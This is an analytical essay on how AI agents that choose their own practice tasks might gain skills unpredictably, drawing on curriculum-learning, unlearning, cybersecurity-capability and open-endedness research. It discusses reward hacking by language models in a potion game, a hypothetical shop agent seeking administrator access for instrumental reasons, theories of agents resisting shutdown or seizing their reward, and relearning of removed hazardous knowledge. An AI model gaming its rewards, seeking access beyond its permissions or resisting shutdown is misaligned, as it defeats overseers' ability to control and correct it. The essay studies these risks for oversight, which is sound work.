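value(*m*) = importance(*m*) × gain on *m* + (importance × gain, summed over all other tasks) + gains from later learning

Suppose a day of practice on late refunds would raise the shop agent's competence on that task by 0.04, but would also make it too quick to refuse requests and lower its competence on address changes by 0.03. If the tasks matter equally, the net gain is 0.01. A day of practice on disputes that raised competence on that task by 0.02 and harmed no others would produce twice the net gain, but an agent that considered only its improvement on the task it practised would choose refunds. The last part of the sum is the hardest to estimate because it depends on everything the agent will practise afterwards.

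An agent that follows learning progress can still be predictable, because it can follow even a poor rule reliably. But the poorer the rule, the more a developer would gain by replacing it, and an overseer's forecasts based on the old rule would then fail.

### An agent with foresight

Pappalardo and colleagues tested whether a language model could provide the foresight that overseers lack in Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures and descends through underground regions. They wrote 256 goals for the game, some achievable almost at once and others only after many steps. Before training began, they had Gemini 3.7 Flash consider all 65,280 ordered pairs of goals and judge whether learning the first would help the agent achieve or learn the second. They repeated this five times with the goals in different orders, and used the share of positive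 answers for each pair as the strength of the link between the two goals.

The system uses these links to estimate each goal's downstream value, meaning how much progress on it could help with goals the agent has not yet solved. Apart from some scaling, a goal's score is

score = √(absolute learning progress) × (importance + downstream value)

The system also sets aside a tenth of the agent's practice for goals the agent rarely or never achieves. The system chooses among these goals by checking whether the agent has mastered other goals that Gemini named as signs of readiness.

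In one set of experiments, only a single target goal counted. After about 1.5 billion steps, the agent with foresight reached the game's dungeon in 44% of attempts, collected 64 pieces of wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. An agent guided by learning progress alone scored 2%, 0% and 0% on the same targets. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the two agents reached a similar level, but the one with foresight learned faster. An agent that practised only the target failed at all four.

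Only the target counted in this comparison, which might seem unfair to the agent without foresight because it had no reason to prefer a useful stepping stone to any other goal. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore ran that agent again with half of the importance spread over the other 255 goals. It learned to defeat skeletons faster, but did worse on the dungeon and still never succeeded with the wood or the furnace. A better reason for caution is that they picked the four targets after trial runs, dropping two candidates that no method had achieved by the end. The experiments show that foresight can make a very large difference, but not how often it does.

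Foresight changed what the agents practised. In the most successful run with foresight on the target of collecting 64 pieces of wood, the agent spent much of its time collecting smaller amounts while its success rate at 64 was still zero. The smaller amounts had no importance of their own, and the agent practised them only because they could help it reach the target. It moved on to the target as it became reliable at the smaller amounts.

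The purpose of such practice may be much less obvious in a business. Suppose the shop's agent starts practising adding up long lists of charges, which no customer has ever asked it to do. Its progress on this skill is 0.05, compared with 0.20 on late refunds. The skill has an importance of 0 but a downstream value of 3, because it would help with disputes and several other unsolved tasks. Its score is √0.05 × 3, or about 0.67. Late refunds, with an importance of 1 and no downstream value, score √0.20, or about 0.45. An overseer who predicted the agent's practice from importance and recent progress alone would expect it to practise sums only when it picked them at random.

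In this system, though, Gemini's judgements are in a file that stays the same throughout training, so an overseer with that file and the agent's record of successes could calculate the chance of each goal being next. An agent that worked out a skill's uses afresh each time, in reasoning it never wrote down, would be much harder to predict.

Even if overseers could predict everything an agent will practice, they would still be uncertain about the results. The 44% success rate on the dungeon is an average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, so runs with the same rule, goals and file ended very differently. Small design choices also affected the results. The system normally traces a goal's benefits through one or two links, and when Pappalardo and colleagues limited it to one, average success on the dungeon fell to 16%.

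The skills an agent ends up with may be easier to predict than the order in which it learns them. When all 256 goals counted equally, agents with and without foresight finished with similar abilities. Both could achieve about 94% of the goals that either achieved, and foresight mainly led the agent to learn some skills earlier. The final abilities differed more when Pappalardo and colleagues let the agent use behaviour it had learned for one goal while pursuing another. With foresight, this agent achieved 41.3% of the goals at least some of the time, compared with 31.6% without it, a difference of about 25 goals. If an agent is good at building on its own skills, both its final skills and the order in which it learns them may therefore be harder to predict.

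### When a language model picks the goals

Some systems, such as Voyager in Minecraft, have no formula for choosing goals and instead ask a language model what to learn next. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that this approach is based on the idea that language models have picked up a human sense of what is interesting from their training text. If so, overseers could use their own intuitions about curiosity to predict the agent's choices.

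Molinaro and colleagues tested this with a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chooses one of six potions and tries to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so solving one can help with another. After a short practice stage, the player chooses potions freely for 144 turns. A surprise test then covers all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes the player could work out from the others. The researchers compared 175 people with five language models, each of which played a text version 50 times. The human data came from an earlier study, which had concluded that learning progress drives people's choice of goals.

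The table shows averages. Variety is the entropy of the player's choices, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of turns spent on each potion. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often. The test column covers the six original potions.

| Player | Repeated the previous potion | Variety | Success during free choice | Success in the test |
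|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

People tended to work through the potions one by one and then go back over the recipes they had found. GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one recipe and kept brewing it, which explains their high scores during free choice and low scores in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but it almost never found the recipe. In all 50 games, the potion it brewed most often was the first on the list. A learner that followed its own progress would have switched potions in all of these cases, because it either had nothing left to learn or was making no progress. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people,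 switched more often than people did and learned little. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the human pattern, though its choices were less varied.

These habits were hard to change. When Molinaro and colleagues told GPT-5 to reason step by step, it repeated itself more, on 98% of turns, although Qwen3 dropped to 69%. Telling the models to behave like university students in an experiment had little effect. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves raised Claude's success during free choice from 7% to 45%, but it still repeated its previous move 96% of the time. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played on a website built to match the one people had used. It repeated its previous choice on 84% of turns and succeeded on 27%.

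Molinaro and colleagues see signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a known way to get positive feedback instead of doing the task as intended. That seems a little harsh, because the instructions never told the models to learn every recipe, and a model could reasonably have thought the goal was to fill as many flasks as possible. But people weren't told to learn every recipe either, and most of them explored anyway. Unlike in the training systems described earlier, the models' weights did not change, and the models learned only from the record of earlier turns in their prompt.

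The models are no longer the latest, and the exact figures are probably a poor guide to a current agent's choices. The differences between models matter more for prediction. Two agents with identical instructions, tools and tasks could learn quite different skills because one runs on Gemini and the other on GPT. A developer who replaces the underlying model may therefore change the curriculum without intending to. The order of a menu can also affect which skills an agent chooses, since Claude favoured the top of the list and Qwen3 the lower part.

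A fixated model is at least easy to predict once someone has observed it, because different runs of the same model behaved much alike. Overseers would have to run this kind of test on the model they use, with tasks like the ones it will face, because how a person would choose skills is a poor guide to how the model will.

### Are some agents unpredictable by definition?

For one class of system, several researchers argue that prediction must eventually fail. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. The products could be scientific papers, game strategies or successive versions of an agent. Let error(*t*, *T*) be the average error when an observer who has watched until time *t* predicts what the system will produce at a later time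 *T*. The two requirements are then:

- Novelty: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later time *T*′ with error(*t*, *T*′) > error(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: for any *t* < *t*′ < *T*, error(*t*′, *T*) < error(*t*, *T*).

Novelty means that the system will always go on to produce something harder to predict. Television static isn't novel in this sense, because an observer who has learned its statistics has nothing more to discover. Learnability means that watching for longer improves the prediction of any given output. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because past channels don't help an observer predict the next one.

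Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to safety in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They argue that if later products are always harder to predict, an observer cannot know today whether they will be harmful, and a system that passes a safety check now may still produce something dangerous in the future. They contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where observers have some basis for prediction because the reward is fixed and the trained system will tend to do what earns a high reward. Hughes and colleagues also describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design".

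Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) had raised a similar worry, based on a different argument, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. The designer of an open-ended system sets up incentives and an environment, much like the regulator of an economy, rather than specifying a product, and the results may be very remote from both. Biological evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence, which people now use for purposes such as birth control. Small changes at the start may also grow into large differences later. Still, Ecoffet and colleagues do not regard prediction as hopeless, because open-ended systems may have "predictable and exploitable attractors", or outcomes that the systems tend towards from many different starting points.

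The argument from the definition is valid, but it applies only to an observer who stops watching at time *t*. Suppose that a forecast's error equals the number of months it looks ahead. The error of a forecast made in January grows without limit as it looks further ahead, so the system is novel. A forecast for December improves the later the observer makes it, so the system is also learnable, and therefore open-ended. Yet a forecast for the coming month always has an error of 1, so an overseer who keeps watching can predict the system's next step as well in the tenth year as in the first.

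The definition also sets no minimum on how fast prediction errors grow. A system would still count as novel if the observer's errors rose slowly towards a ceiling and never passed it. The harder predictions also don't have to concern anything dangerous. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features of a product matter. An overseer who wants to know only whether an agent's next skill involves breaking into computers may be able to predict that quite well, even if the details of the skill are a surprise.

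Prediction also depends on what the observer knows. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that already knows perfect play in the board game Go. The oracle would find nothing novel in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game and astonished human experts with its moves. An overseer who knows an agent's selection rule, goal space and record so far is much better placed to predict its next skills than one who sees only the finished skills, but still knows far less than an oracle would.

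The argument is therefore strongest for systems that actively search for novelty and are overseen by someone whose knowledge does not grow. It is weaker for an agent that follows a known progress rule in a known goal space. Such an agent has no fixed final objective, but its fixed way of choosing goals provides some of the stability that Sheth and colleagues find in ordinary reinforcement learning. It also eventually stops surprising its observer. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in simulated three-dimensional worlds. Its training system drew on 25 billion possible tasks and prioritized those with the most potential for learning. They consider the resulting order of skills interpretable to a human observer, and they note that novelty began to level off after about a month of training. A larger network and a richer set of tasks would have postponed that point.

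However, a known goal space is a demanding condition. The agents in Little-Zoo and Craftax could each choose only from a list. Absolute Zero's proposer writes its own programs, so nobody can list its tasks in advance, even though the designers fixed the task types. Sheth and colleagues place present-day agents that have memory or can modify themselves on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended ones. An agent moves toward the open-ended end as its designers let it invent more of its own tasks.

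Overseers could measure where a particular agent lies on that continuum. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running an open-ended system for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. If overseers did this with the shop's agent and nine out of ten copies took up fraud checks within a week, they could prepare for that skill with some confidence. If the copies learned different skills, a forecast from any single run would be unreliable. The method would capture only the effects of chance in training, so it could not anticipate a change in what customers ask for, which would push all ten copies in the same new direction.

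## Could an agent acquire dangerous skills that nobody asked for?

An agent could acquire dangerous skills even if its list of practice tasks contained nothing dangerous. Practice on harmless tasks can improve harmful skills as a side effect. An agent that sets its own curriculum also tends to add tasks in subjects that a program can grade, such as hacking. An ability that developers removed for safety can look to the agent like an ordinary weakness to fix. Finally, an agent that thinks ahead might conclude that more skill or influence would help it achieve its other goals. There is good evidence that practice has these side effects, but little evidence of agents reasoning ahead in this way.

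### Transfer from harmless practice

Absolute Zero's models practised only on programming puzzles that they had written themselves, yet they became much better at mathematics. On six sets of mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues found that the average score of a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters rose from 27.5% to 38.4% (10.9 points). A coding version of the same model rose from 23.9% to 39.1% (15.2 points). Larger models gained more, from 7.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters to 22.8 for one with 14 billion. The starting model also mattered, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.4 points.

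Zhao and colleagues also looked at six models that other teams had trained on coding problems chosen by people. These models gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics, less than a twentieth of what one model gained from self-chosen practice. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because four of the six started from a version that already scored 37.0% in mathematics and so had less to gain. The other two started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Self-chosen practice still produced three to four times as much improvement, but nobody has shown that choosing its own tasks was the reason. The type of puzzle also made a difference. When the general-purpose model practised only predicting what a program would output, it scored 32.0% in mathematics, and its gain was less than half of what it achieved with the full training.

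The mathematical ability may have been there all along. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites research finding that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it learned from its original training text, and adds few new ones. The paper applies this finding to safety training. If the finding holds, thorough testing before self-directed learning begins might help an overseer by uncovering some of the skills that will surface later. But self-directed learning could still make a skill far more dangerous by raising its success rate from one in a hundred attempts to every attempt.

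Something similar may have happened with hacking. An exploit is a method of using a flaw in a program to do something the program should not allow, such as taking control of the computer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual hacking skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the company's earlier model Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. A month earlier, the company had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

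Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to break into software. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also make the model better at repairing software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the same explanation.

Outside testers agree that there was a jump. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), gathered about fifteen benchmarks and found a major advance in developing exploits but a less clear practical gain in finding flaws. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found a step up over earlier models in its own tests. Neither result shows what caused the jump, and the evidence for the cause is Anthropic's word. A model's training data can also include a lot of security-related code without anyone intending to teach it hacking. A more convincing test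 would be to train two copies of a model, one of them without any security-related material, and compare the exploits they develop.

Researchers have observed that training on self-made coding tasks improves a model's mathematics. Mythos Preview's developer inferred that the model's coding training also improved its hacking, but people directed that training, not the model. It is a further but reasonable inference that an agent practising software repair on its own would become a better hacker, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with working out how the program goes wrong.

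### Practice follows the checker

An agent that sets its own tasks needs every attempt judged, and attempts are much easier to judge in some subjects than in others. The shop's customer-service agent could practise adding up refunds thousands of times a night, because a program can check the total. It would have more trouble practising when to make an exception, say for a customer who was in hospital when the 30 days ran out, because no simple program can tell whether an exception is wise.

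Suppose the agent proposes 50 tasks of each kind, and the system builds a working check for 90% of the sums and 10% of the exceptions. That leaves 45 sums and 5 exceptions, so nine-tenths of the practice goes to arithmetic, although the agent showed no preference for it.

Absolute Zero's check for repeatable output is a filter of this kind. Zhao and colleagues use it to keep the verifier simple, but they expect programs with random outputs to cover a larger class of behaviour and would like to include them later. Because they limited the agent to programming, its results cannot show whether an agent free to choose its subjects would drift towards code. Verifier bias in that sense is an inference from how the training works.

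Hacking has many tools for checking whether an attempt worked. Mythos Preview's testers concentrated on memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write parts of memory that it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues note that these flaws are particularly easy to verify with a standard tool. All 112 that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real.

An agent can also get partial credit for building an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test that divides the work into 16 capabilities and has a program check each one, without a human or model judge. ExploitBench measures models, but developers could use checks like these as training rewards. An agent that never manages a complete exploit would then be more likely to find a step at which it sometimes succeeds, and the selection rules favour such steps.

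Automatic checks can also reward behavior their designers didn't intend. In ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden code. Mythos Preview retrieved the code 226 times, but a second model, used as a judge, classified only 157 of these break-ins as using the intended flaw. Rewarding the model just for retrieving the code would have reinforced the other 69 as well.

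Developers can try to teach judgement by having a language model grade an agent's attempts. Zhao and colleagues avoid this because agents can learn to exploit the flaws of a learned grader. They ground practice in real feedback instead, and suggest extending this approach from code to the web, simulated worlds and even the physical world. For now, code is much easier to grade than restraint, so an agent might become very good at changing a company's software well before it gets any better at knowing when to leave it alone.

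### Gaps left on purpose

Developers sometimes want a model not to know something, such as the biology most useful for making weapons. They can filter the subject out of the training text or train the finished model to lose the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Either way, the model scores badly on the subject, and the score doesn't show whether anyone intended that.

Absolute learning progress is especially awkward here because it sends practice to skills that have declined. Suppose the shop's agent had become able to work out customers' home addresses from scraps of order data. It succeeded 80% of the time until the developers trained it down to 10%. If that task stayed in the goal space, its absolute learning progress would be 0.70. The five tasks from the earlier example have scores that add up to 0.40, so with the same random share of 0.2, the removed skill would get

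0.8 × 0.70 / 1.10 + 0.2 / 6 ≈ 0.54

or 54% of the agent's practice. The rule was meant to repair forgetting, and this looks like a severe case of it.

A different weakness of the learnability reward is that, on multiple-choice questions, complete ignorance can look like the ideal level of difficulty. A model that knows nothing will still be right a quarter of the time when there are four options. With eight attempts per question, that earns an average reward of 0.65, almost exactly the highest average possible. Some of the resulting practice might be harmless, however. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time on one four-option test of risky biology, so an agent could nearly double its score without learning any biology.

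Whether practice would bring back the real knowledge depends on how the developers removed it. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text from which they had filtered risky biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning (further training a finished model) on scientific text about the subject. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards, which were added after the main training, within several hundred steps.

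Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured relearning directly in a much smaller model, with 254 million parameters. They removed ordinary biology in several ways and counted how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of one that had never lost it:

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
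| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to one part of the network, then deleting that part | 92 million tokens |

Filtering made relearning about seven times as slow, but in this experiment every method eventually gave way.

An agent might even recover unlearned material without studying it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of those authors. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set asked for other facts about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, using the same wording as the unlearned questions. The second set was consistently better at bringing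 back the forgotten names, although it never mentioned those authors. Rewording the material in many different ways before unlearning it largely suppressed the effect.

An overseer who blocks practice on forbidden subjects may not stop a removed skill from returning, because the practice that revives it may look unrelated. If other practice accidentally raised a removed skill from 0 to 0.10, its absolute learning progress would also rise to 0.10, and a learning-progress rule would then make the agent start to practise it more.

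O'Brien and colleagues found a similar difference between methods. One safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, quickly failed when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same training left the filtered models' scores on risky biology unchanged. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) examines whether a model can keep learning new tasks while the removed knowledge stays forgotten, which is the useful standard for a learning agent.

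What an agent can learn also depends on its sources of information. An agent that practises only on programs it writes itself, like Absolute Zero, might revive knowledge that is still in its weights, but it can't work out the results of virology experiments it has never read about. An agent with a search tool can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer the biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. If an agent saved such passages in its memory or skill library, it could make up for the missing knowledge without any change to its weights.

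Researchers have observed relearning many times, but they chose the training material. The claim that a self-directed agent would look for such material is an inference from the rule it uses to choose what to learn. The loss of trained refusals is a separate problem, because a model that refuses to use an ability still has it.

### Skills that serve almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that capable agents with very different goals would share some reasons to act. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually do better with more skill and resources, and worse if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gain skills and resources and to avoid being switched off, even if nobody asked it to. Philosophers call such aims instrumental, because the agent values them as means to something else.

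The shop's agent has the goal of settling disputes, and half its delays come from waiting for a supervisor to approve a change. It therefore has a reason to learn how to obtain administrator access, which would speed up almost every case. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider dangerous instrumental goals likely to emerge whatever goal an agent starts with. They also cite a theoretical result that an agent trained to maximise reward would do best by seizing control of the reward and protecting itself, if it could.

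Several things weaken the argument for present agents. An agent may have a reason to seek power and still not do it, and seeking power carries risks. Supervisors may notice and shut the agent down, so asking for access could be the better plan. The value of a new skill also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares only about closing today's dispute gains nothing from a month of study. Bengio and colleagues take a similar view when they propose reducing the danger by narrowing an agent's knowledge, limiting its actions and restricting it to short plans. A self-directed learner is a harder case than most, though, because it is meant to practise now for a later benefit.

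The argument also describes an agent that consistently pursues a stable goal, which language models often fail to do. In the potion game, several models kept brewing the same potion even though learning new recipes took few resources, but a more capable planner might behave differently.

Direct evidence is scarce, and the idea that self-directed learners would choose skills for instrumental reasons remains speculative. Bengio and colleagues mention one model that tried and failed to tamper with its own reward. Zhao and colleagues report that their Llama version, while working on a task, wrote of an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They found this worrying enough to call for more safety research, but an odd sentence in a transcript is weak evidence of a motive. Bengio and colleagues say that the likelihood of catastrophe is very hard to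 determine, and they argue for caution largely because the outcome would be so bad.

A learning-progress rule steers an agent neither towards power nor away from it. Its formula uses only two measurements of competence, so if the agent's record is the same for folding napkins and for breaking into a bank, the two tasks get the same share of practice.

An agent could more easily acquire dangerous skills that nobody asked for if its rule for choosing skills looks ahead, as Pappalardo and colleagues' score does by including a downstream value for how much a skill would help with other tasks. Suppose administrator access has no importance of its own but would help with many unsolved tasks, giving it a downstream value of 5. With progress of only 0.04, it scores √0.04 × 5, or 1.0, compared with 0.45 for late refunds in the earlier example. Access scores higher for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom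 gave, that it helps with nearly everything else. Pappalardo and colleagues' system is limited to a game and a fixed file of judgements, but an agent that judged usefulness in its own reasoning would not have those limits.

An agent might acquire motives even if the rule used to train it has none. Sheth and colleagues suggest that open-ended systems could develop their own drives, much as evolution selected people for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar. An agent trained for years to find new tasks might come to want access to more of them. The analogy doesn't show whether such a drive would appear, or how much training it would take.

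### How exposed each selection rule is

| Selection rule | Transfer | Verifier bias | Removed abilities | Instrumental choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute learning progress | Yes | Yes | High just after removal, or once the skill starts to return | None in the rule |
| Learnability reward | Yes; observed from code to mathematics | Yes; Absolute Zero accepts only repeatable programs | High if the agent sometimes succeeds, even by guessing | None in the rule |
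| Failure diagnosis, as in SENTINEL | Yes | Yes, but company rules keep practice close to the job | Low unless the job involves the missing skill | Only through the model that writes the tasks |
| Gaps in the skill library | Limited, since the weights do not change | Lower if a skill only has to run | High if the search favours empty categories | Possible if the model rates usefulness |
| Foresight about later benefits | Yes, and sought deliberately | Yes | High if the missing skill would help with many others | Highest |

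Transfer is hard to avoid for any agent that changes its weights, because it depends on how practice changes the network, not on why the agent chose the task. The other risks depend more on the rule for choosing tasks. For instance, an agent that looks for gaps in its skill library could treat a category that developers had deliberately emptied as the best place to add a skill. SENTINEL is the least exposed, mainly because its tasks stay within one company's customer service. An agent that used the same diagnosis for software security work would have much less protection.

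## How fast do skills grow under a self-chosen curriculum?

Choosing practice tasks well helps an agent learn more from the same amount of training, but the advantage is moderate in the best-matched experiments. It is less certain that the gains continue, because the published runs are short and some level off. Even moderate gains can be a problem for overseers, because an agent can go from rarely succeeding at a task to succeeding reliably between two scheduled safety tests.

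### How much targeting adds

Wang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning followed by SENTINEL raised a banking agent's pass rate from 25.0% to 60.8%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, raised it to 48.3%. Starting from that fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning on a fixed task list raised the pass rate to 55.8%, compared with 60.8% for SENTINEL. Targeting therefore accounts for 5.0 of the 35.8 points gained.

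The other three experiments show the same pattern. The table gives pass rates in per cent, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B):

| Stage of training | Banking, 27B | Banking, 9B | Retail, 4B | Airline, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0 | 9.2 | 73.3 | 56.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 48.3 | 39.2 | 75.8 | 68.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on fixed tasks | 55.8 | 45.0 | 85.0 | 76.2 |
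| Or reinforcement learning with SENTINEL | 60.8 | 47.5 | 88.3 | 81.2 |
| SENTINEL's advantage over fixed tasks | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

The larger banking agent gained 12.5 points over the fine-tuned model with SENTINEL and 7.5 with the fixed list, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio was also about 1.7 for the airline agent, and about 1.4 for the other two. These ratios are only a rough guide to speed because they compare how much the agents improved under the same training settings. They also leave out the computing Kimi-K3 needed to write the tasks.

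Part of the advantage is that fewer attempts are wasted. SENTINEL raised the share of attempt groups with mixed results, which are the useful ones, from 43.0% to 56.7% in airline and from 56.6% to 64.1% in retail. In banking, the share rose only from 57.7% to 61.2%. That is 6% more useful groups, far too few to explain a gain 1.7 times as large. The content of the tasks probably explains most of the difference, although luck may have contributed, since there were only 120 test attempts. In another experiment, a banking agent trained on 486 generated tasks that were not based on its mistakes scored 58.3%, less than SENTINEL's agent scored with 78 generated tasks and the original list.

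Targeting can help much more when most tasks are still out of reach. Suppose that *N* tasks form a chain, and the agent can learn each one only after mastering the one before. If it practises at random, only 1/*N* of its attempts go to the task it can currently learn, so perfect choices could make it up to *N* times as efficient. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) used this argument to explain early results in Minecraft, where players need simple items to make advanced ones. The agent had to obtain any of 107 items on request, and an item counted as learned if the agent obtained it more than 5% of the time. With random practice, it learned 17 items. With a learning-progress curriculum and a bonus for finding items it could not yet reliably get, it learned 82. The bonus also helped when the agent practised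 at random, so the curriculum accounts for only part of the gain, and each figure comes from a single run.

Larger models seem to benefit more from choosing their own practice. Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) measured models' average scores on coding and mathematics before and after self-play. The average rose by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. The two larger models started at 40.2% and 40.1%, so room to improve doesn't explain the difference between their gains. The largest model gained more than the smallest only in mathematics; in coding, they improved by 3.6 and 3.7 points respectively.

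Those figures compare each model with an earlier version of itself, so they do not show how much the choice of tasks contributed. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. Its model writes complete practice environments as programs, such as small logic games, with a hint for each. It then attempts each game with and without the hint. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the game is solvable and that the model can still learn from it, so the model gets a higher reward for designing it. A second part of the reward favours games that the model wins about half the time.

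Liu and colleagues also trained the same models on 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty. Across eight tests, SPADE's average was higher than this baseline's by 1.6 points with 4 billion parameters, 1.7 with 8 billion and 5.3 with 30 billion. About a point of the largest margin came from the baseline getting worse at competition mathematics. Even so, results from small models probably understate how much targeting would help a large one.

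### Do the gains continue?

On tests similar to its practice tasks, Absolute Zero's smallest model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. SPADE's gains held late into a 400-step run. These runs are short, so they are weak evidence of how an agent's skills would grow over months of practice.

Skill growth can plateau because the agent runs out of new ideas for tasks. SPADE's model normally reads outside documents, such as mathematics web pages and science textbooks, before it designs a game. Liu and colleagues estimated that out of 100 games, about 68 were effectively different when the model had these documents, compared with 4 when it did not. *Dr. Zero* (2026), a paper on agents that learn to search for information, likewise attributes the poor results of earlier self-play methods on open-domain questions to a lack of varied data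 and tools. An agent with access to the web may therefore keep improving for longer than Absolute Zero, which learned only from its own programs.

Another possible limit is the ability of the original model. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave Absolute Zero's models and the untrained originals many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model's chance of success in one attempt is *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

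1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose practice raises *p*, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 0.02 to 0.50, a 25-fold increase. With 200 attempts, the original model succeeds 98% of the time and the trained model practically always, so the advantage almost disappears. Chae and colleagues found this pattern on real tests. The trained models did better with few attempts, while the originals caught up or went slightly ahead with many, though their lead was not statistically significant. Self-play had apparently made the models more reliable without enabling them to solve new kinds of problem.

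Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that self-play cannot teach a model solutions it had no chance of producing at the start. In practice the limit is less strict, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. But a solution that turns up once in a billion attempts will almost never appear in training, so training will almost never reward it. The experiments covered only the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models and one method of self-play. They suggest that overseers should test the starting model with hundreds of attempts at each dangerous task, because a handful could miss a skill that practice would bring out.

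A better formula for choosing tasks might not remove the limit. R-Zero, another self-play system from 2025, gives its proposer the highest reward for tasks that the solver gets right half the time. When Chae and colleagues added a similar reward to Absolute Zero, the final score on their validation problems fell by 2%. They also found that the model's answers became less varied during training, which makes it less likely to discover new approaches.

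Trained agents can apparently outperform the model that writes their tasks. Kimi-K3 wrote all of SENTINEL's new tasks, yet the trained agents overtook it in three of the four experiments. On airline tasks, for example, the agent passed 81.2% of attempts and Kimi-K3 passed 75.0%. Wang and colleagues explain that Kimi-K3 has the relevant rules available when it writes a task and can check the solution by running it, whereas the agent has to find the rules while talking to a stubborn customer.

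Agents that learn by writing notes can also get worse. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods in which an agent saves lessons from each web-browsing task and consults them later. On one large benchmark, with tasks in their usual order, the better method raised the average score by 1.5 points, a difference small enough to be chance. When the tasks were shuffled, the score fell to 4.5 points below that of an agent with no memory. The usual order ran roughly from easy to hard, which is also the order that a learning-progress rule tends to produce. An agent that chooses its own tasks might therefore avoid some of this harm, but the study did not test one.

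Ye and colleagues also ran each experiment three times and found that adding a memory made the results more variable in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks in GitLab, a website for managing code, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points to 7.8. Early luck affects which lessons an agent saves, and those lessons affect what it does later. Some saved lessons were wrong, such as advice to use a programming interface when the agent had only a web browser. An overseer who measured how fast a skill grew in one run could easily misjudge how fast it would grow in the next.

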